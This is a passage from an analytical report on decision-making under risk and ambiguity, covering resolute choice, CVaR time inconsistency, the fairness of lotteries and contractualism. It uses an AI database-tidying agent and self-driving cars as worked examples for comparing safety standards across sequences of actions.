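People who dislike ambiguity mostly choose afresh. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) gave 157 participants a chance to win €10 by betting on the colour of a numbered card drawn from a bag. The bag held 66 red cards and 134 blue or yellow cards in unknown proportions, with the same mix of colours among odd and even numbers. Participants first named one colour for an odd card and one for an even card. Naming blue for one and yellow for the other gave a known chance of 67 in 200, slightly better than the 66 in 200 for red.

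The participants then learned whether the winning card was odd or even, and chose a colour again. This information removed the hedge, because blue alone or yellow alone has unknown odds. An ambiguity-averse person who judges the new situation by itself will switch to red, while one who is time-consistent will keep the original colour. About a third of the participants were ambiguity-averse, and violations of time consistency were about twice as common as violations of consequentialism. Bleichrodt and colleagues take this as a reason for descriptive models to drop time consistency. The result is weak evidence about what a designer should do, particularly since participants could lose at most a €10 prize.

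### Carrying out the plan regardless

McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book. Lotito illustrates it with Hammond's example of a person considering an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and stop before it harms him. His second choice is never to start, and the worst result is addiction. But once he has started, he will want to continue. A myopic person becomes an addict, a sophisticated person never starts, and a resolute person starts and then stops as planned, although by then he would rather continue.

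The example also shows why many people distrust resolute choice. When the person stops, he does something he thinks is worse than the alternative, only because he had planned to. His resolution may have changed what he wants, but then he no longer needs to be resolute. Otherwise, it is unclear why his earlier preference should outrank his present one. Gustafsson devotes a chapter of *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) to the case against resolute choice. In its favor, Trautmann and Wakker (2010) argue that it can make plans time-consistent for people who care about fair procedures, without their having to remove any options in advance.

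For an AI agent, the psychological difficulty mostly disappears, since a programmer can have the software run whatever command it draws. The more serious worry is that an agent that always obeys the draw will run a command even when it can recognize that the result would be disastrous. Resolute choice does not require this, because the plan can include an exception for commands that the agent has evidence are destructive. Even before the draw, a plan with this exception is better than one of always obeying. The exception stops the deletion in the Sampler case but makes no difference for the 1,000 look-alikes, because the agent has no evidence against any one of them.

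### Counting the risk already borne

Machina replies that the mother has no reason to want a second flip. The risk that Benjamin ran in the first flip is, in a phrase that Lotito quotes, "gone in the sense of" consumed or borne, but it is still relevant. After the flip, the mother should still compare complete lotteries, including the branch that did not occur. Giving Abigail the treat completes the even lottery that the mother wanted. The person with the white ball can reason the same way. At 9.05 she includes the 89% chance of an orange ball in both options, so she faces the same comparison as at 8.55 and reaches the same answer.

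Machina's agent behaves the same way as a resolute chooser, and Lotito treats the two approaches as substantially equivalent. But Machina's agent does not have to act against its present preference, because that preference depends on the past.

Bradley and Stefánsson apply similar reasoning to the second flip. If the mother tosses again only when Benjamin loses, his overall chance of getting the treat is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and Abigail's is 1/4. The first flip was meant to give the children equal chances, and the second would undo that. This answer assumes that only Benjamin can get a second flip. If the mother would have granted either child one after a loss, their overall chances would still be equal. The extra flip would then be pointless but not unfair, and her only reason to refuse it would be that she has to stop somewhere.

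Counting past risk is harder to justify when nobody has a claim to an equal chance. Suppose two companies are each about to run command 412, and neither knows whether it is the harmful one. One company drew the number at random, and the other picked it last year and never changed it. Their databases, commands and evidence are identical. If the company that made the draw counts the 999 commands it did not select, it can go ahead, while the other must stop. Yet the unselected commands can no longer help or harm anyone, so it is hard to see why they should matter. Bradley and Stefánsson similarly treat a fair chance as a lasting benefit to the person who had it, but see no such benefit in sticking to a bet whose odds will become unknown before the choice.

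*Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* raises a more general doubt about counting past risk. It examines cases that seem to support doing so and attributes the result in each to something other than an attitude to risk, such as an outside commitment or a hidden decision point. This explanation would fit the mother, who has in effect made a promise to two children and does not need a new theory of risk to justify keeping it.

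### Binding oneself in advance

An agent that expects to change its mind can make doing so impossible or attach a penalty to it. Delage and colleagues, who trace the idea to work by Strotz in the 1950s, suggest three ways for a manager to commit to the result of a die roll. She can have a third party carry out the action the roll selects, sign a contract that penalizes any departure from it, or announce the plan so that her reputation depends on following through.

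When a catastrophe is possible, the penalty for abandoning the plan has to be very large. After the draw, a company that applies the worst-case rule rates Safe 1,005 above the selected command, so only a penalty greater than 1,005, which is a bigger loss than the disaster itself, will keep it to the plan. Having a third party carry out the command works only if that party is indifferent to the harm or reasons differently about risk, because one that shares the company's criterion has the same reason to disobey.

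Binding also prevents the agent from changing course for good reasons. If an engineer discovers overnight that command 412 is the destructive one, a bound agent runs it anyway. The contract can make an exception for such discoveries, but someone then has to decide which ones qualify. Binding also does not show that the earlier judgment was right, only ensures that the agent follows it.

### Rejecting the criterion

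The remaining option is to take the reversal as proof that the criterion is flawed. Delage and colleagues say they would not argue against someone who rejects every criterion that can favour a randomized policy. They add that many people routinely use such criteria and may do worse by their own measure if they ignore randomized policies.

Rejecting only those criteria is not enough, however, because a measure that never favours a mixture can still make plans unravel. Conditional value-at-risk is one. Suppose the agent's database needs tidying on only 1% of days, and on all other days the agent does a job worth 10 for certain. The company scores its plans by CVaR over the worst 1% of cases. If it plans to use Safe, the worst 1% consists of the tidying days, each worth 5, and the CVaR is −5. If it plans to use Gamble, the overall probability of disaster is 0.00001, so disasters make up only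 a thousandth of the worst 1%, and the CVaR is

0.001 × 1,000 + 0.999 × (−10) = −8.99.

This is lower than the −5 for Safe, so the company plans to use Gamble. When a tidying day comes, the company applies the same measure to that day alone. Gamble now scores 91 and Safe scores −5, so the company changes its plan, although only the day's work has been drawn at random.

Someone who insists on consequentialism, reduction and time consistency in every problem is left with expected utility. When the concern is catastrophe, this is less restrictive than it may seem, because expected utility lets a designer count a disaster as heavily as she likes. If deleting the database is bad enough, Safe is the better choice both before and after the draw. Expected utility is more restrictive when the probabilities are unknown, because the designer has to supply them. For a policy with known odds, rejecting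 the unstable criteria is probably the best reply. For one with unknown odds, a designer may reasonably keep the worst-case rule and carry out the command that is drawn, with an exception for any real evidence about that command.

### Inspecting the action before it runs

The objection is persuasive in Sampler's bad branch largely because it seems that someone should step in. If someone can, the policy to evaluate is the filtered one, which consists of the draw, the check and whatever happens to commands that fail the check. The company can choose all of this in advance, so the intervention is part of the plan.

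Suppose a check stops 90% of the deletion commands that Sampler draws, and the agent follows Safe whenever the check stops a command. The probability of catastrophe falls to 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. The filtered policy is worth

0.999 × 10 + 0.0009 × 5 − 0.0001 × 1,000 ≈ 9.89,

compared with 8.99 without the check.

The check will probably also stop some harmless commands. Each false alarm lowers the payoff by 5, the difference between 10 and the payoff of Safe. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the value falls to about 9.64. The check is worth having as long as it stops no more than about 18% of the harmless commands.

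Instead of following Safe, the agent could draw again until a command passes. Benjamin's second flip is sensible here because no one has a claim on the first result. With 5% false alarms, redrawing is worth about 9.89, and the probability of catastrophe is still only about 0.0001. But redrawing gives a bad command more chances to get through, and if the check stops harmless commands more often than harmful ones, it makes catastrophe more likely than having no check. For example, if the check stops 99% of harmless commands and 90% of deletions, the agent would delete the database about 1% of the time, ten times as often as with no check.

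The 90% catch rate depends on both the check and the policy. Suppose Sampler's 0.001 probability of a destructive command is split between two commands, one with probability 0.0009 that the check always catches and one with probability 0.0001 that it always misses. If further training moves all of that probability to the second command, the catch rate drops from 90% to zero, even though the check is unchanged. A company that changes the agent therefore has to measure the filtered policy again.

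### What a catastrophe proves

After a catastrophe, people want to know whether someone made a mistake and whether to keep using the policy. The result bears directly only on the second question. A company that knew the true odds and chose Gamble over Safe chose well by expected value, even if the first use destroys the database. If a company carelessly deploys an agent that causes a catastrophe one time in ten, a single use will probably go well, so a reviewer who judges by results will probably not fault the company.

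But companies seldom know the true odds, and then a bad result is informative. Suppose a company thinks there is a 95% chance that the catastrophe rate is 0.001, as it should be, and a 5% chance that it is really 0.1. It uses the agent once and loses the database. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the rate is 0.1 becomes

(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001) = 0.005 / 0.00595 ≈ 0.84.

A single catastrophe has raised the company's probability for the higher rate from 5% to 84%, because a catastrophe is 100 times as likely under that rate. Another use is now worth about −75, so the company should stop. A single use without a catastrophe would have lowered the 5% only to about 4.5%. The company had good reason not to be completely certain of the lower rate at the start, because then even a catastrophe would not have changed its estimate.

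Whether the company deserves blame depends on what it believed beforehand. With a 5% suspicion, the overall probability of catastrophe was about 0.006 and each use was worth only 3.99, so the company should have followed Safe and would have been at fault even if nothing had gone wrong. With a 1% suspicion, each use was worth 7.99 and the choice was sound. The same catastrophe would then raise the suspicion to about 50% and reduce the value of another use to about −41, so the company should stop even though its original choice was right.

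A check lets a company gather this kind of evidence without losing the database. If the check is equally likely to catch a bad draw under either rate, a blocked deletion is also 100 times as likely under the higher rate, so it too raises the suspicion from 5% to 84%. A company that records only the disasters that get past its check will on average miss nine bad draws for every one it counts.

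## Is a lottery fairer when someone will be harmed whatever is done?

A lottery can be fairer than choosing a victim, but only when the options are about equally bad and the people at risk have equal claims to be spared. Even then, its main benefit is protection against bias, which a fixed rule can sometimes provide too. So far, this report has given each policy a single payoff, regardless of who gained or lost. When losses fall on particular people, two policies with the same total payoff can affect those people very differently.

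### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

Two patients, Ann and Bob, have swallowed the same poison, and the hospital has one dose of the antidote. They are alike in every relevant way. The hospital can give the dose to Ann or toss a coin. In the table, 1 stands for recovery and 0 for death.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give the dose to Ann | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |
| Toss a coin | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |

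The values in each cell add up to 1, so the expected total is the same under both policies. Many people would still prefer the coin, because it gives Bob a chance.

The economist Peter Diamond used a case of this form in 1967 to attack a theorem that John Harsanyi had published in 1955. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes the dispute. Harsanyi assumed that each person follows expected utility, that society does too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every person is. These assumptions imply that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Diamond objected to the assumption that society follows expected utility. If it does, and it is indifferent about which patient gets the dose, it must value the coin toss exactly as much as giving the dose to Ann.

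Epstein and Segal also quote a judge who shared Diamond's intuition. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. Judge Baldwin, who presided at his trial, held that the victims should have been chosen by lot. He thought this was the fairest method, and the only kind that guards against "partiality and oppression".

To give the coin toss a value, Epstein and Segal apply a welfare function to people's expected utilities. One symmetric version is

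W = (sum of expected utilities)² − (1 − λ)·(sum of their squares),

where λ is at least 0 and less than 1, and a lower λ means more concern for equality. With λ = 0, giving the dose to Ann scores 1 − 1 = 0, while the coin toss scores 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. (A mother's preference for tossing a coin between her children has the same structure, and the same problem of whether to toss again.)

### Nature's lottery

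Harsanyi (1975), in *Nonlinear social welfare functions*, denied that lotteries promote fairness. Even if they did, he argued, nobody would need an artificial one, because accidents of birth and life history already distribute luck at random. He asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than the "great biological lottery produced by nature". By this reasoning, the hospital could treat whichever patient comes first in the alphabet, since nobody chose their surname to get the antidote.

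Epstein and Segal agree that a natural draw can be as good as an artificial one, but they deny that this makes randomizing worthless. They imagine that surgeons can transplant organs without cost or risk, so when someone's organ fails, the state could force a randomly chosen healthy person to swap. One person suffers either way, so a utilitarian is indifferent. But in their model the forced swap makes things worse, because the natural draw has already happened and the two people no longer have equal claims to the healthy organ.

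Harsanyi's reply shows that devices other than a coin can be fair, but it doesn't show that every arbitrary rule is. An alphabetical rule burdens the same people each time the hospital runs short, and whoever writes the rule may know whom it favours. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, gives the example of surveys that select people by birth date. Most people don't mind this, but few would accept it as a way to hand out valuable prizes unless someone had drawn the dates at random.

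### Counting the unfairness in the outcome

Another reply still ranks the options by expected social welfare but changes the numbers in the table. If the hospital wrongs Bob by simply picking Ann, his outcome is worse than if he had died after a fair toss. Suppose it is worth −0.2 instead of 0. Giving the dose to Ann then totals 0.8, and the coin toss still totals 1. The philosopher John Broome defends the view that all considerations of fairness can be counted as part of the outcomes in this way.

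Bradley and Stefánsson treat a chance of getting the antidote as a good with diminishing value, so a 50% chance is worth more than half as much as certainty. If certainty is worth 1 to each patient and a 50% chance is worth 0.6, tossing a coin between the two patients has a total value of 1.2, compared with 1 for picking Ann.

Either adjustment gives the intuitive answer, but Fleurbaey warns that almost any preference can be made to fit the principles of rational choice once a result may include the history that led to it. Putting a number on the unfairness limits this somewhat, because the same number applies to other choices. If the unfairness counts as 0.2 of a life, the hospital should toss the coin even when the delay cuts the antidote's chance of working from 100% to 85%. Someone who finds that unacceptable values fairness at less than 0.15 of a life.

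### Equal chances or equal results?

Suppose the hospital has a third option, an experimental drug that it can give to both patients. The drug has an even chance of saving both and otherwise saves neither. The expected number of survivors is 1 under all three policies.

| | Equal chances? | Equal results? |
|---|---|---|
| Give the dose to Ann | No | No |
| Toss a coin | Yes | No |
| Give both the experimental drug | Yes | Yes |

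Fleurbaey reports the common intuition that each policy in such a list is better than the one above it. An evaluator who looks only at each patient's prospects can't distinguish the coin from the drug, and one who looks only at final distributions can't distinguish the coin from picking Ann.

*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009 working paper; journal article 2010) argues for judging risky situations by the final distribution of welfare. Its main example is a change in climate that will either help people near the poles and hurt people near the equator, or do the reverse. Suppose everyone now has a welfare of 5, and half the world will end up with 10 and the other half with 0. If the two scenarios are equally likely, everyone's expected welfare is still 5, so an evaluator who cares about equality of prospects sees no harm. Yet she knows she will deplore the result in either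 scenario.

The same reasoning counts against tossing a coin. An observer who already knew how it would land, and who cared equally about both patients, would be indifferent between tossing it and picking Ann. The hospital can infer this indifference without knowing how the coin will land. In his 2006 draft, Fleurbaey compares the coin to a device with the winner's name written on it. A coin that is about to land heads is in effect such a device with the name covered. An impartial evaluator doesn't care whose name it is, so covering it should make no difference.

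Fleurbaey proposes replacing each possible distribution of welfare with the equal level that would be just as good, and then averaging these levels. If one survivor out of two is as good as both patients having a welfare level of 0.25, then picking Ann and tossing the coin both score 0.25, while the experimental drug scores 0.5.

This criterion has a consequence that many people will dislike when a catastrophe is possible. It favours an even chance of two deaths over one certain death. Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that the problem extends to anyone who assigns a score to each number of deaths and averages the scores. Fleurbaey illustrates it with two people:

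| | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen person dies | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each runs a separate 50% risk | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both live or both die | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each step down the table lowers the probability of exactly one death by 0.5 and raises the probabilities of no deaths and of two deaths by 0.25 each. An evaluator who approves the step from a chosen victim to separate risks because it equalizes the chances of dying must also approve the next step, from separate risks to a shared fate. So she can't prefer equal risks and also prefer to avoid large disasters.

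Fleurbaey gives up the aversion to large disasters. Most people would rather give a group of n people a 1/n chance that they all win $10 than give $10 to one of them for certain, and he thinks losses should work the same way. He allows an exception where many deaths together would prevent later generations from existing. The exception seems too narrow, since a town that loses many people at once also loses those who would have helped the survivors.

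He also concedes that the wish for a fair chance is not pure illusion, because people who wait for a draw can hope, and they value that hope. This gives little support to a draw that a machine makes in milliseconds, because nobody has time to hope. Another reason holds even when the draw is instant: a coin prevents the hospital from favouring Ann because, in his example, she is "the niece of the king's butler".

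### What each person could accept beforehand

Contractualists hold that a principle is acceptable if it can be justified to each person affected. They compare complaints one person at a time, so many small benefits can't add up to outweigh one grave harm. When a policy is risky, they disagree about whether to compare people's prospects or what eventually happens to them.

Frick (2015) defends ex ante contractualism in *Contractualism and social risk*. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* defines this as the view that we should act on principles that satisfy the strongest individual claim, where a person's claim depends on a policy's expected value for them.

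Suppose an AI agent tidies the databases of 1,000 self-employed people. Exactly one database has a hidden fault that will make the fast command destroy it, but nobody knows which.

| | Safe | Fast command |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's expected value beforehand | 5 | 8.99 |
| Worst individual result | 5 | −1,000 |
| Total for all 1,000 | 5,000 | 8,990 |

Everyone's expected outcome is better with the fast command, so nobody has a complaint against it beforehand. An ex post contractualist replies that one person, though nobody yet knows who, will certainly end up 1,005 worse off than under Safe, while each of the others would be only 5 worse off under Safe. On this view, complaints are compared one at a time, and the victim's is far stronger, so the company should use Safe.

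The ex post comparison gives the same result when only one database in a million is faulty, even though the fast command then gains the group almost five million. Applied consistently, this comparison would rule out most useful activities that will eventually kill someone, including road transport.

But the ex ante view makes a policy's acceptability depend too much on ignorance. If an engineer learns that the faulty database is number 412, its owner now has a complaint of 1,005 and the fast command becomes unacceptable, although the number and size of the harms have not changed. (The company should skip number 412 if it can.) A company could keep its policy acceptable by not finding out which database is faulty. When everyone faces the same odds, ranking policies by individual prospects also gives the same answer as adding up everyone's expected welfare, a method contractualists wanted to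 avoid. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the view has other implications contractualists would find very hard to accept, and recommends the ex post approach.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes to discount complaints by objective risk rather than by what people know. The fault is already in database 412, so on this proposal its owner has the full complaint even before anyone finds the fault. If the agent instead picked one database to delete by a truly random draw, each owner would have only a 0.001 risk and a heavily discounted complaint. The proposal is therefore more lenient towards Sampler than towards Gamble, although Sampler is usually viewed with more suspicion. The victim seems to have little reason to care about the difference. If a seed determines the agent's draws, the victim's fate may also be as settled as it is with a hidden fault.

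Compensation can remove much of the disagreement when the harm is lost data, though it can't make up for a death. If each of the 999 lucky owners pays about 1.01, the victim ends up with 5, as under Safe, and the others keep about 8.99. Nobody is worse off than under Safe, either before or after the outcome is known. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why victims are owed such payments, since on that view they had no complaint when the risk was imposed.

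### One against five

Suppose a lifeboat can reach either one swimmer or a group of five before they drown. The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 for tossing a coin even in cases like this, because each person has as much to lose as any other. A weighted lottery is a compromise that gives each group a chance of rescue in proportion to its size, here 5/6 for the five and 1/6 for the one.

| | Expected deaths | Survival chance of the one | Survival chance of each of the five |
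|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted lottery | 1.67 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Fair coin | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The lotteries give the lone swimmer a chance of rescue but increase the expected number of deaths. People who agree on a rule before they know where they will be swimming have reason to reject both lotteries, because each person's chance of survival is 0.83 if the boat always goes to the larger group, 0.72 with the weighted lottery and 0.5 with the coin. This argument weakens if some people can expect to be alone more often than others, for example because they live on a remote stretch of coast.

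Caring about equal chances does not require a weighted lottery either. Under the welfare function W above, a planner who can save only one of two people should toss a fair coin. Even when the choice is between saving one person and saving two others, W is highest if the planner always saves the two, whatever the value of λ, because the gain in total expected utility outweighs the inequality. Epstein and Segal require a preference for randomizing only between options that society considers equally good.

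People can also have unequal claims to be spared when the same number would be harmed either way. If one of two people caused the danger by driving drunk, an equal lottery gives the other a 50% chance of being harmed by that recklessness. The case for a coin flip is stronger when nobody can reliably tell in time who was at fault.

A lottery to choose who is harmed is indefensible if a harmless option is easily available. If the hospital had had two doses, tossing a coin would have been impartial but would have killed someone needlessly. Similarly, Sampler's designer can't justify the draw by appealing to fairness if she could have removed the deletion command, even if the draw exposes every customer to the same risk.

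### Lotteries for self-driving cars

Nagler and Helbing (2018) propose that autonomous systems facing moral dilemmas should randomize their decisions and give everyone the same weight. They argue that favouring any group would weaken the incentive to reduce risks for everyone. A manufacturer that always protected its passengers, for example, would have less reason to protect pedestrians. They also insist that engineers should try to reduce such dilemmas, not merely manage them.

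An article in Vice lists random choice among seven ways to program a car for an unavoidable crash, but objects that there is no value-free way to decide among them. Even with random choice, someone has to decide which manoeuvres to include and what odds to give them. In a much-discussed scenario, a car can swerve into an eight-year-old girl, swerve into an 80-year-old woman, or drive straight on and kill both. If all three manoeuvres have equal odds, each person has a 2/3 chance of being killed. Excluding the option of driving straight on lowers this to 1/2 for each, so even someone who cares only about equal chances should exclude it. Giving everyone "the same weight" is also ambiguous when the groups differ in size, since it could mean tossing a fair coin, holding a weighted lottery or always sparing the larger group.

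Exact ties will be rare. If the car estimates that swerving left would kill one person with probability 0.3 and swerving right would kill another with probability 0.4, deciding by a fair coin raises expected deaths from 0.3 to 0.35. A designer might reasonably randomize only when the difference between the two probabilities is smaller than the error in the car's estimates. The manufacturer would also have to record the odds and the draw, because a victim's family has no other way to check that the car drew lots.

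A fixed rule, such as braking hard and staying in the lane, avoids this burden of proof and lets other people predict what the car will do. Who is harmed then depends on where people happen to be, much as in Harsanyi's natural lottery. Whether that is fair depends on who is usually in the car's path. If it is mostly cyclists on roads without a cycle lane, the rule puts the risk on the same people every time, and a manufacturer that knows this can't claim to have left who is harmed to chance.

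## Over a sequence of actions, what should be kept safe: each action, each step or the whole run?

The whole run matters most, because losing a company's data does the same harm whichever step causes it, and small risks at each step add up. But limiting the run's total risk is not enough by itself. The agent has to keep track of the risks it has already taken, and it may still take an action that is certain to do harm, as long as it does so rarely. Banning individual actions prevents this, provided the agent can tell which actions to ban.

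### Four standards and two databases

The usual model of an agent that acts repeatedly is the Markov decision process. In this model, a state fully describes the agent's situation at one step, and a run is a complete sequence of states and actions. For an agent that tidies databases, the state might record which databases still exist and which the agent has copied.

A company could hold such an agent to any of these standards:

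- a limit on expected harm, which adds up the losses in a run and averages over all the ways the run could go
- a limit on the probability that a run contains any catastrophe at all
- a limit on the risk at each step, given everything that has happened so far
- a ban on every action that fails a safety test, however unlikely the agent is to draw it.

Suppose the agent has to tidy two databases, one after the other, and faults in the two are independent. The company sets a limit of 0.001 on each of four quantities: the average number of deletions per run, the probability that a run contains any deletion, the probability of deletion at any step, and the probability of deletion from any single action.

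| Policy | Average deletions per run | Probability of any deletion | Highest probability at a step | Highest probability for an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, then Gamble | 0.002, fails | 0.001999, fails | 0.001, passes | 0.001, passes |
| Sampler, then Sampler with a new draw | 0.002, fails | 0.001999, fails | 0.001, passes | 1, fails |
| Sampler, with one draw for both databases | 0.002, fails | 0.001, passes | 1, fails | 1, fails |
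| Sampler, then Safe | 0.001, passes | 0.001, passes | 0.001, passes | 1, fails |
| Gamble, then Safe | 0.001, passes | 0.001, passes | 0.001, passes | 0.001, passes |

Sampler followed by Safe passes everything except the ban on unsafe actions. Gamble followed by Safe has the same expected value, 13.99, and passes that too, so nothing here is a reason to randomize. (A coin toss can help an agent use up a limit on expected harm exactly, as it did with a single database, but it can't get a forbidden action past a ban.)

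If an agent uses Gamble twice, each step is within the step limit, but the run has almost twice the probability of a deletion permitted for one step. A company that relies on a step limit therefore has to know how many steps a run will have.

The limit on the probability of any catastrophe has a different weakness, which is that it ignores how many catastrophes happen in a run. Suppose Sampler uses one random draw for both databases, as could happen if the software reuses a seed. About one run in 1,000 then loses both databases, but under the limit this is no worse than losing one. Once the first database is gone, the limit therefore gives the agent no reason to spare the second. Expected harm includes the second loss, but it also treats a 0.001 probability of losing 1,000 databases as no worse than a certain loss of one, which many people would reject.

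Both limits on the run can also fail if the agent reapplies them partway through. Suppose the agent uses Gamble on the first database and nothing goes wrong. If it then applies the limit only to the rest of the run, using Gamble on the second database looks acceptable, because the remaining probability of a deletion is only 0.001. This turns the run limit into a step limit. To keep to the original limit, the agent must count the first risk even though it caused no deletion. This resembles Machina's proposal to count risks already borne, but it is easier to defend here. The first database survives in 999 runs out of 1,000, so an agent that stops counting the first risk once the database survives will take the second risk in almost every run.

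### Measuring the total or measuring each step

A company that uses a risk measure instead of a simple limit faces the same choice. It can apply the measure once to the total loss of the run, or apply it again at each step, as *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* does. If L₁ and L₂ are the losses in a two-step run, the risk is either

ρ(L₁ + L₂) or ρ₁(L₁ + ρ₂(L₂)).

In the second formula, ρ₂ measures the risk of the second loss given what happened at the first step, and ρ₁ then treats that number as if it were a sure loss. The two formulas always agree when risk is measured by expected loss, but they can recommend different actions when it is measured by CVaR.

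Suppose the agent first does a job that earns 10 with probability 0.99 and loses 100 with probability 0.01. It then tidies a database with Safe or Gamble, and the company scores whole runs by CVaR over the worst 1%. If the agent always uses Safe, the worst 1% are the runs in which the first job failed. Each of them loses 95 in total, so the CVaR is 95. If the agent instead uses Gamble after a failure, and Safe otherwise, the worst 1% are still the same runs. They now lose 90 with probability 0.999 and 1,100 with probability 0.001, so the CVaR is

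0.999 × 90 + 0.001 × 1,100 = 91.01.

The company therefore plans to use Gamble after a failure. When a failure occurs, the company applies CVaR to the remaining choice. Safe scores −5 and Gamble scores 91, so the company now rejects Gamble, the action it had planned to take. Including the 100 already lost raises both scores equally and doesn't change the choice.

The reversal happens because the failed runs already fill the whole worst 1%, so CVaR averages over everything that can happen in them, which gives their expected value. After a success, a deletion would put a new run among the worst 1%, and using Gamble there as well would raise the CVaR to about 180. Measured over the total, CVaR therefore makes the agent careful after a success and indifferent to risk after a failure, which few companies would want. The earlier plan to use Gamble on rare tidying days failed for the same reason.

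Measuring risk again at each step prevents this reversal, since the plan already uses the measure that the agent will apply later. But the resulting number is hard to interpret. The plan with Gamble after a failure scores 100 + 91 = 191, more than twice its CVaR over the total, because the calculation takes the worst 1% of second steps within the worst 1% of first steps, which is one run in 10,000.

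The stepwise score also depends on when information arrives. Suppose one database in 100 is suspect and has a 10% probability of a hidden fault, while the rest have none. The overall probability of a fault is still 0.001, so Gamble's CVaR over the total is still 91. Then add a warning light that comes on for suspect databases just before the command runs, too late for anyone to intervene. With the light on, the worst 1% of cases are all deletions, so the risk at that point is 1,000. The light comes on in exactly 1% of runs, and those are the worst 1% when assessed from the start, so the stepwise risk of the run is also 1,000. The light has not changed the probability of any result, so a measure that is law-invariant at each step need not be law-invariant for the run.

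Measuring the total avoids this problem but requires more memory. The best way to tidy the database may depend on how the first job went, even when the database is in the same condition. One sound method adds the running total to the state, so the agent can account for past gains and losses. But the running total can take any value, which makes the calculations slow.

A designer who fixes the whole policy in advance can use the total without worrying that the agent will revise its plan partway through, and she can explain what the number means. She should still check what the policy does after a bad start. For an agent that replans as it goes, stepwise measurement is probably better, because the agent will then at least carry out its plans.

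### An error in splitting CVaR into steps

Engineers have looked for a way to minimize the CVaR of the total without tracking the running total. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed tracking a risk level instead, a number between 0 and 1 that is easy to divide into a grid. Many later papers adopted the method, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the method can choose the wrong policy no matter how fine the grid is.

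The method starts from a formula that is correct for a fixed policy. If a fraction ζ of the worst share β of all runs pass through a state that has probability p, they are the worst βζ/p of the runs through that state. The average payoff in the worst share β is then a weighted average, over the states, of the average payoff in the worst βζ/p of runs through each state. The weights are the fractions ζ, chosen to make the result as low as possible.

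The trouble begins when the method also has to choose the policy. In the counterexample that Hau and colleagues give, the agent has an even chance of receiving 10 with nothing to decide. Otherwise it chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 with probability 0.4. The aim is to make the worst half of runs as good as possible on average. If the agent takes the sure 0, the worst half averages 0. If it gambles, the worst half contains all the losses of 50 and some of the runs that pay 10, so the average is

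(0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14.

The best achievable figure is therefore 0, but the stepwise method reports 4.

It does so because it reverses the order of moves. In reality, the agent settles on an action, and that action then determines which runs make up the worst half. The method instead fixes where the worst half falls and then chooses the agent's action, as if the guard with two sites could watch the attacker set out before choosing where to stand. If all of the worst runs pass through the state with the choice, the method chooses the gamble, for an average of 40. If few of them do, it chooses the sure 0. The least favourable division puts 60% of the worst runs in that state, and the average is then 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The two actions tie at that division, so the method may well recommend the gamble, whose true score is −14.

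Hau and colleagues prove that a similar method does choose correctly for value-at-risk. They also find that a published stepwise formula for entropic value-at-risk, a relative of CVaR, gets the risk wrong even for a fixed policy. Methods that track the running total don't have this problem.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain that a policy that responds to the risk level can be scored at a level that does not match where its bad runs are. In another counterexample from Hau and colleagues, the method's policy reaches a certain state at level 0.5 and picks an action suited to that level. With that action, however, the whole worst half of runs passes through that state, so the correct level there is 1, at which the same policy would have picked a different action. Godbout and Durand prove that the error can make a policy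 look safer than it is but never riskier, which is the more dangerous kind of error when the goal is to avoid a catastrophe.

They also show that a single calculation cannot yield the best policy for every degree of caution, which had been a hoped-for advantage of the method. In the same example, agents that start out concerned with the worst 25%, 50% and 75% of runs all reach the same state with a risk level of 0.5, yet each needs a different action there. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each degree of caution.

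Their analysis covers only deterministic policies, to separate the environment's risk from the risk that a policy adds by randomizing. This restriction excludes little when CVaR is applied to the total over the run. An agent that remembers its run could make all its random draws at the start, which turns a randomized policy into a mixture of deterministic plans, and a mixture never has a better CVaR than the best plan in it.

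### A transplant at a random time

Measuring risk at each step can favour randomizing if the measure is not CVaR. *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* reports that a randomized policy can be strictly better than every deterministic one when the measure is a version of mean semi-deviation that averages the shortfall without squaring it. The paper illustrates this with a patient who needs an organ transplant.

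Each month the patient can wait, with a 0.118% probability of dying, or have the operation, which kills her with probability 9.2% and otherwise gives her about 610 more months on average. These figures are illustrative. Waiting forever has the higher expected value, about 847 months compared with about 554 for the operation. When risk is adjusted for month by month, the best deterministic policy in the paper is to operate at once, and the best randomized policy is to wait with probability 0.9873 and operate with probability 0.0127, drawing again each month.

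The gain is small. By the paper's equations, operating at once is worth about 424.7 risk-adjusted months, waiting forever about 424.0, and the randomized policy about 427.6. Most of the gain seems to come from the quirk that made a die attractive to the manager with five projects. Mixing in the option to wait lowers the month's mean from about 468 to 429, so a death on the operating table falls short of that mean by less. The paper instead says that a long wait "dilutes" the probability of dying in the operation, but the operation is just as dangerous in the fifth year as on the first day.

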